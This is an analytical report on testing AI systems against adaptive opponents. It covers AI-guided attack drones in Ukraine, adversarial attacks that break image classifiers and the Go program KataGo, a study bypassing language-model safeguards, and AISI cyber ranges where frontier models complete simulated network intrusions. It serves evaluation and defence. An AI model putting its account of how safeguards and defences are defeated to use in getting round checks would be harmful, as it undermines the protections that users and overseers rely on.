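| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released |

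Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software faults and considerable for fake images. Both judgements concern the models of early 2024. The judgement on software faults also assumes that better models will not greatly change the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. An analyst updating that judgement should check this assumption first.

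"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies a six-step risk assessment to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six of the studies incomplete. According to the paper, an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk. The paper also attributes some of the field's disagreements to these gaps, because researchers who reached different conclusions had often examined different steps.

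The framework's most useful feature for someone filling in its six blanks is that it separates existing defences from those that people would still have to build. An existing spam filter works against a machine-written scam on the first day, whereas a new detector may take a year to build. But the framework has no blank for time, so an analyst could fill in all six and still not know how long people would be exposed before the new defence arrived.

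The paper itself gives other limits of the framework, which does not weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and covers only threats that somebody has thought of. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats the six steps unchanged.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises the risk by another 5%. An analyst who compares each model only with the previous one will report a small marginal risk ten times, while the total risk rises by 63%. Comparing every model with the same early baseline avoids this.

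### Four levels of test

Once the claim is complete, the evaluator has to decide how much freedom to give the opponent in the test.

| Level | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No response | Low: a set of stored cases or a few days on a range | Whether the system works when nobody resists |
| 2. Known countermeasures replayed | Moderate: equipment, and a set of runs for each countermeasure | Whether responses already on the list reduce the gain |
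| 3. Opponent free to search for new responses | High: skilled people and time | Weaknesses that nobody had listed |
| 4. Both sides adapt over several rounds | Highest: two teams, and repeated changes to the system | Whether the owner can recover, and how long the gain may last |

Level-two tests are common in Ukraine. *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that eight manufacturers flew small attack drones at targets under several types of electronic warfare in the spring of 2026, and that some models completed all the trials. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a 2024 test at a Ukrainian range, which a reconnaissance drone from the American firm Shield AI passed while seven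 powerful jammers operated at once.

Such tests need more flights as the list of countermeasures grows. In 20 flights, a drone with a true hit rate of 80% will usually score between 13 and 19 hits, and one with a true rate of 40% between 4 and 12, so 20 flights are just about enough to tell the two apart. Testing against five kinds of countermeasure takes 100 flights, 20 for each, and the result applies only to those five.

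A list of countermeasures can miss ones that few engineers would think to include. In one test described in *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025), marines approached an autonomous weapon system inside a cardboard box, and its sensors did not detect them. A test like this can prove that a weakness exists, but a team that finds none might have found one with more time or resources, so the choice of the opponent's budget matters a great deal.

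A level-three test can also make a system look worse than it is, because the owner might repair the fault within a week, and only a level-four test gives the owner that chance. Level-four runs take so long that evaluators will have few to compare, and one clever player can sway the result. War also tests both sides over many rounds, but it has no control group.

A static test is enough if the other party has no reason to respond, if the response would come too late to matter for the decision at stake, or if a physical limit prevents a response. An evaluator who relies on a physical limit should check that it blocks every response on the list. A navy cannot shrink an aircraft carrier to hide it from a program that searches satellite photographs, but it might build a decoy.

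### AI guidance for small attack drones

A forecast from July 2024 shows how the form works. It came from Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a defence technology accelerator set up by the Ukrainian government. In Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), he said that most units flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and that new pilots might manage only 10%. The rates were falling as jammers cut the link between pilot and drone. He predicted that drones operated by AI could reach about 80%. A simple targeting system, which locks on to a target through the camera and flies the last stretch without the pilot, would cost about $150 a drone by his estimate.

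| Blank | The statement of July 2024 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Ukrainian units with AI-guided FPV drones | A tiny share of drones in 2024, large-scale use later |
| Over whom | Russian forces, by implication | Russia has similar technology |
| By what measure | Share of drones that hit | Interview estimates, a count of hits and a pass mark |
| By how much | From 30–50% to about 80% | Estimates of 70–80%, without a controlled comparison |
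| For how long | Empty | Empty |
| Against which responses | Jamming of the pilot's signal | Decoys, camouflage and jamming elsewhere, without hit rates for each |

In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, which appears to confirm the forecast, but the figures came from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom had drones to sell. CSIS calls the change a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges it gives allow for anything from 3.5 to 8 times. From Makarchuk's starting point of 30–50%, a rise to 80% is only a 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement. Pilot skill probably explains much of the difference in starting points, because operators told CSIS that most missions succeed 10–15% of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%, so guidance that brings everyone to 80% helps novices far more than experts.

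It is also unclear what the 80% is a share of. The guidance takes over only when the drone is close enough for its camera to hold the target. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), one Ukrainian manufacturer says that units struggled to bring such drones within range of a target at all. Suppose half the drones get that far, and 80% of those hit. The hit rate is then 80% per lock-on but 40% per launch, which is the middle of the old range.

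The answer changes again if the measure is cost per hit. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 40% of the time, so each hit costs $1,250. Adding $150 of guidance raises the hit rate to 80% and lowers the cost per hit to about $810. If Russian countermeasures then cut the guided drone's hit rate to 52%, each hit costs $1,250 again. The guided drone still hits more often than the ordinary one, but it no longer saves money per hit.

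The Ukrainian army as a whole also wasn't getting much from the technology when Makarchuk spoke. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total. Even if AI had raised the hit rate of each of those 10,000 by 40 percentage points, the average across all the drones would have risen by about 0.2 points.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. The institute's finding is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025. RSIS (2026) reports that by July 2026 Ukraine was also using large numbers of AI-guided drones with ranges of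 30–200 kilometres, but those are a different weapon from the one in the forecast.

In September 2026 the Ukrainian government announced a test of seven manufacturers' guidance systems. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven firms passed.

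Three attempts cannot establish one firm's hit rate, since a drone that hits half the time would still pass the test half the time. The combined result across firms is more informative. If every drone had a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more firms would pass only about 6% of the time. With an 80% chance, six or more would pass about 84% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the technology works at a test range on drones somewhat larger than many FPVs. But it counts as a level-one test because the published description mentions no jamming, decoys or other resistance.

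*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This shows growing use, but not necessarily a higher hit rate. A force that went from 40 hits in 100 launches to 400 in 1,000 would have ten times as many hits at the same 40% hit rate.

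Several of the responses on the list have already appeared:

- **Disrupt.** Many Russian jammers protect only a few hundred metres around a valuable target, and a drone that locks on from outside that circle can ignore them. But a Ukrainian drone maker said in the summer of 2024 that the Russians were jamming along the front line instead, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone just after launch.
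- **Evade.** Russian forces use decoys and camouflage. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software in reply, so both sides are adapting.
- **Substitute.** From mid-2024 Russia used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. This gave it much of what AI guidance promised without any need to understand the Ukrainian software, and Ukraine has since adopted the same method.
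- **Copy.** Russia was using drones with image recognition by late 2023, before Makarchuk spoke, though they had faults. It presented a light attack drone with automatic homing in June 2024 and announced serial production eleven months later.

Copying matters most for the second blank, because Ukraine may gain no advantage over Russia if both armies' hit rates rise equally. CSIS thinks encrypted software slows Russian copying considerably but does not measure the delay.

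A testable version of the claim might make two predictions, with numbers that are only illustrative here. The first is that from January to June 2027, Ukrainian units will hit vehicles with at least 60% of the guided FPV drones they launch, compared with 40% of the unguided drones flown by the same pilots. The second is that the gap between Ukrainian and Russian hit rates will widen by at least ten points over those months, even if Russian forces use decoys, camouflage and jamming all along the front. To test the first prediction fairly, a unit would have to assign guided and unguided drones to missions at random, which few commanders would accept during a war. A range trial with jammers and decoys would be a practical second best.

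### How defence ministries check suppliers' claims

Makarchuk was talking to a news agency, but suppliers make similar claims to ministries deciding what to buy. Critics of the American system have found some of the same details missing there.

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, object that popular benchmarks test language models on fixed sets of questions. In a search of research preprints, they found that studies of such benchmarks grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% dealt with defence, and most of those concerned text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. Jensen and Atalan want the Pentagon to run uplift studies, which compare people doing the same task with and without AI, and to test systems in degraded conditions with several parties acting at once. An uplift study would supply the claim's measure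 and amount. It would not show how an opponent responds unless somebody plays the opponent, so the Pentagon would need both reforms.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that some companies have marketed language models as able to replace intelligence analysts immediately, often without accounting for the models' tendency to produce false information. It also criticises overly pessimistic claims. Several studies had warned that language models escalate simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war, but these studies used the models without any adjustment. In the paper's own experiments, simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced escalation. The earlier studies had not accounted for the owner's ability to adapt the model. However, the paper is defending its own results, and a simulated crisis is still quite different from a real one.

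They recommend that the Pentagon build its own team to check vendors' claims independently. Plummer goes further and wants an independent team to try to break any AI system before the military uses it to select or attack targets. Other changes have reduced the Pentagon's capacity for such checks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. In October 2025, Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the year's defence bill would roll back requirements for tests that show whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible.

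By March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was looking for a more automatic solution, a system that would continuously assess new models against "mission-specific benchmarks as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). This would help buyers keep up with new models. To keep up with opponents as well, the Pentagon would have to revise the benchmarks whenever an opponent changed its methods, even if no new model had appeared.

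## Testing a system against an opponent who has studied it

A level-three test lets the opponent search for responses that nobody has listed, so its result depends on how well the opponent searches. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, have spent years learning to run such searches properly, mostly by finding faults in one another's tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to what they learned. The procedure below largely follows its advice and also suits other kinds of system.

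1. Write down the threat model.
2. Freeze the system, so that everyone knows which version the result describes.
3. Tell the opponent everything about how the system works, and provide a copy if possible.
4. Have the opponent design a response to this particular system, since attacks borrowed from elsewhere may miss its weaknesses.
5. Set the opponent's budget of time, money, computation and attempts, and report it with the result.
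6. Repeat the search whenever the system changes.

Designs leak, so a test should assume the opponent has the design, though owners may object to handing it over. Security engineers have assumed since the 1880s that an enemy will learn how a system works. Carlini and colleagues allow the owner to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the opponent cannot work it out by probing the system. The location of the randomly placed customs scanner meets this standard, because smugglers can know the odds without knowing where the scanner is today.

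The budget deserves as much thought as the opponent's knowledge, as the case of Enigma shows.

Evaluators have to search for attacks again after each change to the system, because developers tend to fix the attack they have just seen. A good score against that same attack shows only that the fix worked. Evaluators should also measure how the system performs when nobody is attacking it, since a spam filter that blocks every message would withstand any attack but would also block legitimate mail.

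A threat model protects the system's owner as well. If a firm claims that its classifier withstands small changes to a picture, an attacker who fools it with a large change has not refuted the claim. A buyer would still want to know that the larger change worked, and the evaluator can report it separately.

### Scoring each input against the strongest attack

An evaluator will usually try several attacks on the same set of inputs. An opponent can choose a different attack for each input, so the system's lowest accuracy under any single attack may overstate how well it would do against that opponent. Suppose a classifier names four pictures correctly when nobody attacks it. If one attack makes it misname only the first two and another makes it misname only the last two, its accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an opponent who picks the right attack for each picture can reduce it to zero.

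| Picture | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under the stronger attack for that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Against the best single attack, A, accuracy is 50%. Against an opponent who picks the right attack for each picture, it is 25%. In symbols, let *f*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the system gets input *x* right under attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. The two scores are then

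best single attack = minimum over *a* of [average over *x* of *f*(*a*, *x*)]

per input = average over *x* of [minimum over *a* of *f*(*a*, *x*)].

The per-input score is never higher than the other score. Carlini and colleagues recommend it partly because it prevents confusing comparisons in which one defence looks better under attack A and another under attack B.

Per-input scoring assumes that the opponent can find out which attack works, either by rehearsing on a copy or by trying again after a failure. A smuggler who goes to prison if his first attempt fails cannot try again. If he also has no way to rehearse, his best plan is to use attack A, and 50% is the fairer figure. Evaluators should state in the threat model whether the opponent can rehearse or retry.

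### Three rounds of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a program misread it. By 2017 most attempts to build classifiers that read altered images correctly had failed, and several teams had turned to detecting the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and tested against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

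Six of the ten methods proved much weaker than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector was present. One detector that had caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of stronger ones by an attacker still unaware of it, and it raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew everything about the detectors beat all ten. Five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits.

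Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but had no access to the trained version. Against one detection method, this attacker succeeded 98% of the time and had to alter the pictures only 4% more than without the detector, so keeping the trained detector secret gave almost no protection.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand a fully informed attacker, though none came with a mathematical proof. Most attacks on classifiers alter the input in small steps, using slight changes in the program's output as a guide towards a mistake. Seven of the nine defences made this guide unreliable, so standard attacks failed, but other search methods could still find the mistakes. Athalye and colleagues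 defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

One defence's inventors considered a broader attack than the ones they ran but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they ran left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues carried out the broader attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

After these results, researchers began testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. Almost nobody did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer defences were any stronger. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and defeated all thirteen. Almost all of the inventors had run adaptive attacks of their own,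 but many had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They spent their effort working out how each defence worked and which part of it mattered, and they concluded that this step cannot be automated.

The counts may exaggerate how often defences fail, because Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies and a researcher who breaks a defence has more reason to publish than one who fails to. But the studies' designs reduce this problem. The 2018 list covered every paper at the conference that met the stated conditions, and the 2020 team reported every defence it first chose. That team also sent its results to the inventors of all thirteen defences, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

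Adversarial training has lasted better than other defences. Developers attack their own classifier while it is learning and teach it the correct answers for the altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the two defences of this kind on their list. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and the other kept 15%, with smaller changes allowed. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) still called adversarial training a "partial exception" to the rule that adapted attacks eventually get past a defence. However, a classifier trained against one kind of change may fail under another.

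Combining adversarial training with another technique can make it less effective. One of the 2018 defences added a new way of encoding images, and its inventors reported 80% accuracy under attack. An attack designed for the combination reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained the system against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that kind of attack.

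Some researchers instead prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can fool the classifier. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is, but it covers only particular pictures. At least when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, it also covered much smaller changes than the best unproven defences appeared to withstand.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent safeguards for language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts. Attackers' success rates had been near zero for most of these safeguards in their original evaluations.

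### Exploitability

With image classifiers, an attack either works or fails. In a game, a player can also do slightly better or worse, so researchers can measure how much a weakness costs. For a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss,

exploitability of strategy *s* = *v* − minimum over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

Here *u*(*s*, *t*) is the average result for a player using *s* against an opponent using *t*, and *v* is the value of the game. The opponent's best response gives the minimum.

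In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the game's value is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Player's wins | Player's losses | Average result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Random, one third each | 33% | 33% | 0 |

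Against opponents who choose moves at random, this player breaks even, just as a perfect player would, and could play thousands of them without discovering its weakness. An opponent who notices that the player favors rock will play paper every time and win an average of a quarter of a point per round, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory, has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. A researcher can still train an opponent to beat one particular program and measure how often it wins. This gives a minimum for the program's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more often. If both sides play each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so a program that wins only 3% of games against a trained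 opponent has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, well above any human. Its developers had trained it mainly by playing it against itself, which many researchers expected to remove any weakness that was easy to find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training an adversary, a second program that learned only to beat KataGo.

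The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy for its move in any position but had no access to its internal workings. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary won by leading KataGo to misjudge a large ring of its own stones. It won 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far better than any human.

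The second adversary loses to amateur Go players. In games against it, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until the move before it lost the stones.

People could use the weakness too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and several other programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

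KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that occur during the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slight variation on the original attack to win 47% of games against the same version with deeper search.

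In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued practice on attack positions. For the second, in each of nine rounds, they trained the program to beat the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary to beat the program. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring.

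The table gives some results for KataGo and the version trained over nine rounds. Search is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

| Version attacked | Search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
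| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the differences between them do not measure progress exactly. But they show that a defence which almost completely stopped the known adversary did not stop the next one. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost 81% to a new adversary that had used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program.

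The defences did help, since with deep search the defended program was considerably harder to beat than the original. Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make an attack require too many resources to be practical. The weakness also matters only to someone who faces an opponent. It makes little difference to a player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, so a static test of its strength is still a good guide for that purpose.

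### Dota and poker

OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, faced a much wider range of human opponents. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. It then played all comers online for several days, and OpenAI reported that the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The matches used a restricted version of the game, with 17 characters instead of more than a hundred.

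OpenAI Five's thousands of games against people who wanted to win are far better evidence than a test on stored cases. But the challengers had only a few days, and none of them could train a program against a private copy. Go players studied and played against KataGo for much longer, about three years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either of its weaknesses before their adversarial programs did. OpenAI Five's record supports the claim that it could beat almost any human team that met it without long preparation, but it is weak evidence of how it would have done against a prepared opponent.

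In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling ran a test closer to the one on KataGo. They tested several strong programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount. Their opponent was an approximate best response, a program that is given another program's strategy and searches for profitable replies without working out the perfect one. It won more than three big blinds a hand, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. The programs would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses only 0.75 of a big blind on average. The same test found no profitable reply to DeepStack, a newer program.

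DeepStack's result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the program had no weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that the test relies on poker-specific rules of thumb, so it can miss replies that those rules do not suggest. They also describe a more general method of approximating a best response, which another team developed at about the same time as their own work. An opponent trained with this method beat a copy of the Go program AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with a moderate amount of search.

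### Why ratings miss this

Players of chess and Go usually compare programs by rating. Under the common Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 1,000-point Elo lead means an expected score of 99.7%. Elo gives each player a single rating, which works only if anyone who beats a strong player will usually beat a weak one too.

The Go results do not follow this rule. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Suppose KataGo's rating is 1,000 points above an amateur's. The adversary loses to the amateur, so its rating from games against amateurs would be lower than the amateur's. The formula therefore predicts that the adversary will win fewer than three games in a thousand against KataGo, but it wins about 970.

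If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and they all meet equally often, the three players end up with the same rating. The rating formula then gives each player an even chance in every match, which is wrong for all three pairings. In practice, an opponent that has studied the program is usually missing from the pool because nobody has built it yet, so the program's rating reflects only the opponents it has played.

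KataGo is a clear counterexample to some researchers' earlier argument that such circles become rare among highly skilled players, which would make ratings safer to rely on for the best programs. This case does not show how common the problem is in other games, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An evaluator can check for the problem by reporting results against each type of opponent separately and including at least one opponent trained to beat the system.

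### Whether the tests give the opponent too much

One could reasonably object that such tests assume an opponent nobody will meet. Few smugglers own a copy of the scanner, and few criminals can spend thousands of days of computer time on one weakness. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would have a financial motive to fool a self-driving car. A test with an unlimited opponent could lead a buyer to reject a system that would have worked well for years.

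The Go experiments give this objection some support, because the automated attack was much less effective without access to the program it faced. The adversary that won 97% of games against KataGo won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

Finding the weakness took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but the human expert beat Leela Zero with the same idea, needing only records of the adversary's games. Once someone has found and explained a weakness, later opponents may be able to use it after an afternoon's study. An evaluator should therefore estimate the effort needed to find a weakness separately from the effort needed to use it, and ask how quickly the knowledge would spread.

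Secrecy also protects a system less well when opponents can try it repeatedly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study attackers who can submit pictures to a classifier and see only its final answer. They report that, with enough attempts, such attackers can do as well as fully informed ones. The number of attempts then becomes the main limit on an attacker, and the system's owner can try to tighten that limit by detecting and refusing suspicious series of requests. In their experiments, these active defences helped, but attackers who adapted to them got through unless the defence adapted too.

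Researchers disagree about whether to limit the opponent's computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that an artificial limit is meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no safer than one that takes one second. Tseng and colleagues count a Go program as more robust if an adversary needs more computation to beat it. Each position makes sense at a different scale. Nine extra seconds will deter nobody, but an opponent who would gain £10,000 from an attack will not spend £1 million on it.

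The evaluator can avoid settling this in advance by plotting how often the opponent succeeds across a range of budgets. Readers can then look up the budgets they expect their opponents to have. The following invented example uses two security systems.

| Opponent's budget | Attacks that succeed against system P | Attacks that succeed against system Q |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 5% | 30% |
| £10,000 | 40% | 35% |
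| £100,000 | 95% | 40% |

A shop worried about amateurs should buy P, while a bank that expects organised criminals should buy Q. A report with only the first row or only the last would lead one of them to buy the wrong system.

The attacker's budget on the curve can be money, attempts or, for pictures, the amount of change allowed. Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the budget until the attack always succeeds. With no limit on changes, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so a curve that levels off below 100% is a sign of a fault in the attack. The resources the owner uses should be plotted too. KataGo's loss rate against the adversary fell from 97% to 72% as its search grew from 4,096 positions a move to 10 million, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

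### When the attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the system is strong, that the attacking team was weak or that someone made a mistake. Carlini and Wagner nearly made such a mistake. They adapted an attack that had beaten earlier detectors, but one of the ten detectors still caught 60% of their altered pictures. They found that the attack suited this detector badly, which made its search keep failing, so they switched to a different attack. Had they stopped at the first attempt, they would have overestimated the detector.

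How much a failure should reassure an owner depends on how often the team would have found a weakness that was there. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 80% likely that a system has a serious weakness. A strong team, which would find it nine times out of ten, looks and finds nothing. The probability of a weakness then falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 29%.

If the team would have found it only one time in five, the same calculation with 0.8 in place of 0.1 gives 76%. The weak team's report barely changes the probability, although both teams would write that they found no problems.

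The evaluator can measure a team's skill by giving it systems with known faults, some of them planted for the purpose. If the team finds only two of ten planted faults, its failure to find faults in the system being tested should not reassure anyone. Finding nine is stronger evidence of skill, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks on the attack itself. Giving the attack a larger budget should never lower its success rate. If doubling the length of the search changes the result, the team stopped too early. Random guessing should not find weaknesses that the designed attack missed, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with less. If any of these checks fails, the team should repair the attack before reporting on the system.

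A system's builders are often the first to attack it, and they have usually spent months convincing themselves that it works. An independent team has less reason to stop early, but it needs time to understand the system. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. A contract for a week of testing may therefore pay for only about a day of attacks.

No test can rule out that a better team would have succeeded. But an evaluator can report who searched for faults, how long they spent, what access they had and how many planted faults they found. Readers can then judge whether any opponent in the threat model would have done better.

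## Testing hacking ability against defenders who respond

In most tests of hacking ability, the AI system looks for weaknesses in a network that stays the same, just as KataGo's opponents searched for ways to beat it while it stayed the same. A successful attack is good evidence that the network is weak, but poorer evidence that the system would give its owner an advantage over organisations whose staff would notice the attack and try to stop it.

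### What a cyber range leaves out

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used for practice attacks. Testers set a goal, such as taking control of a particular server, and record how far the attacker gets. They can then reset the network and run the attack again, which a company would not allow on its live network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a series of these ranges. AISI acknowledged in 2026 that the ranges had no defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts, and no active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch a network during an attack and act to stop it.

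On a range with no defender, every completed attack counts as a success, even if a real security team would have had time to stop it. Suppose an attack takes 15 hours and sets off a single alarm, which is equally likely to come at any moment. A security team that needs three hours to cut the attacker off will succeed if the alarm comes in the first 12 hours, which happens 80% of the time. A team that needs 12 hours, perhaps because nobody works at night, will succeed 20% of the time. If the attack takes only five hours, the first team's chance falls to 40% and the second's to zero.

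The results are harder to interpret because the test didn't penalize attackers for setting off alerts. An attacker told to stay hidden might have set off fewer alerts, but it might also have been slower, because avoiding notice usually takes time.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that it had succeeded only on a network with no active defences.

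AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for both models and for a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. The attacker started each run with access to the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, did better than the one AISI first tested.

In December AISI announced results on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike the earlier ranges, no chain of weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur gives the exact counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*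 and adds that an infrastructure fault ended one GPT-6 Astra run early.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

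The comparison among the three models on Zero Energy is the most informative, because all three faced the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs there. If the runs were independent and its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but they would still describe only one network.

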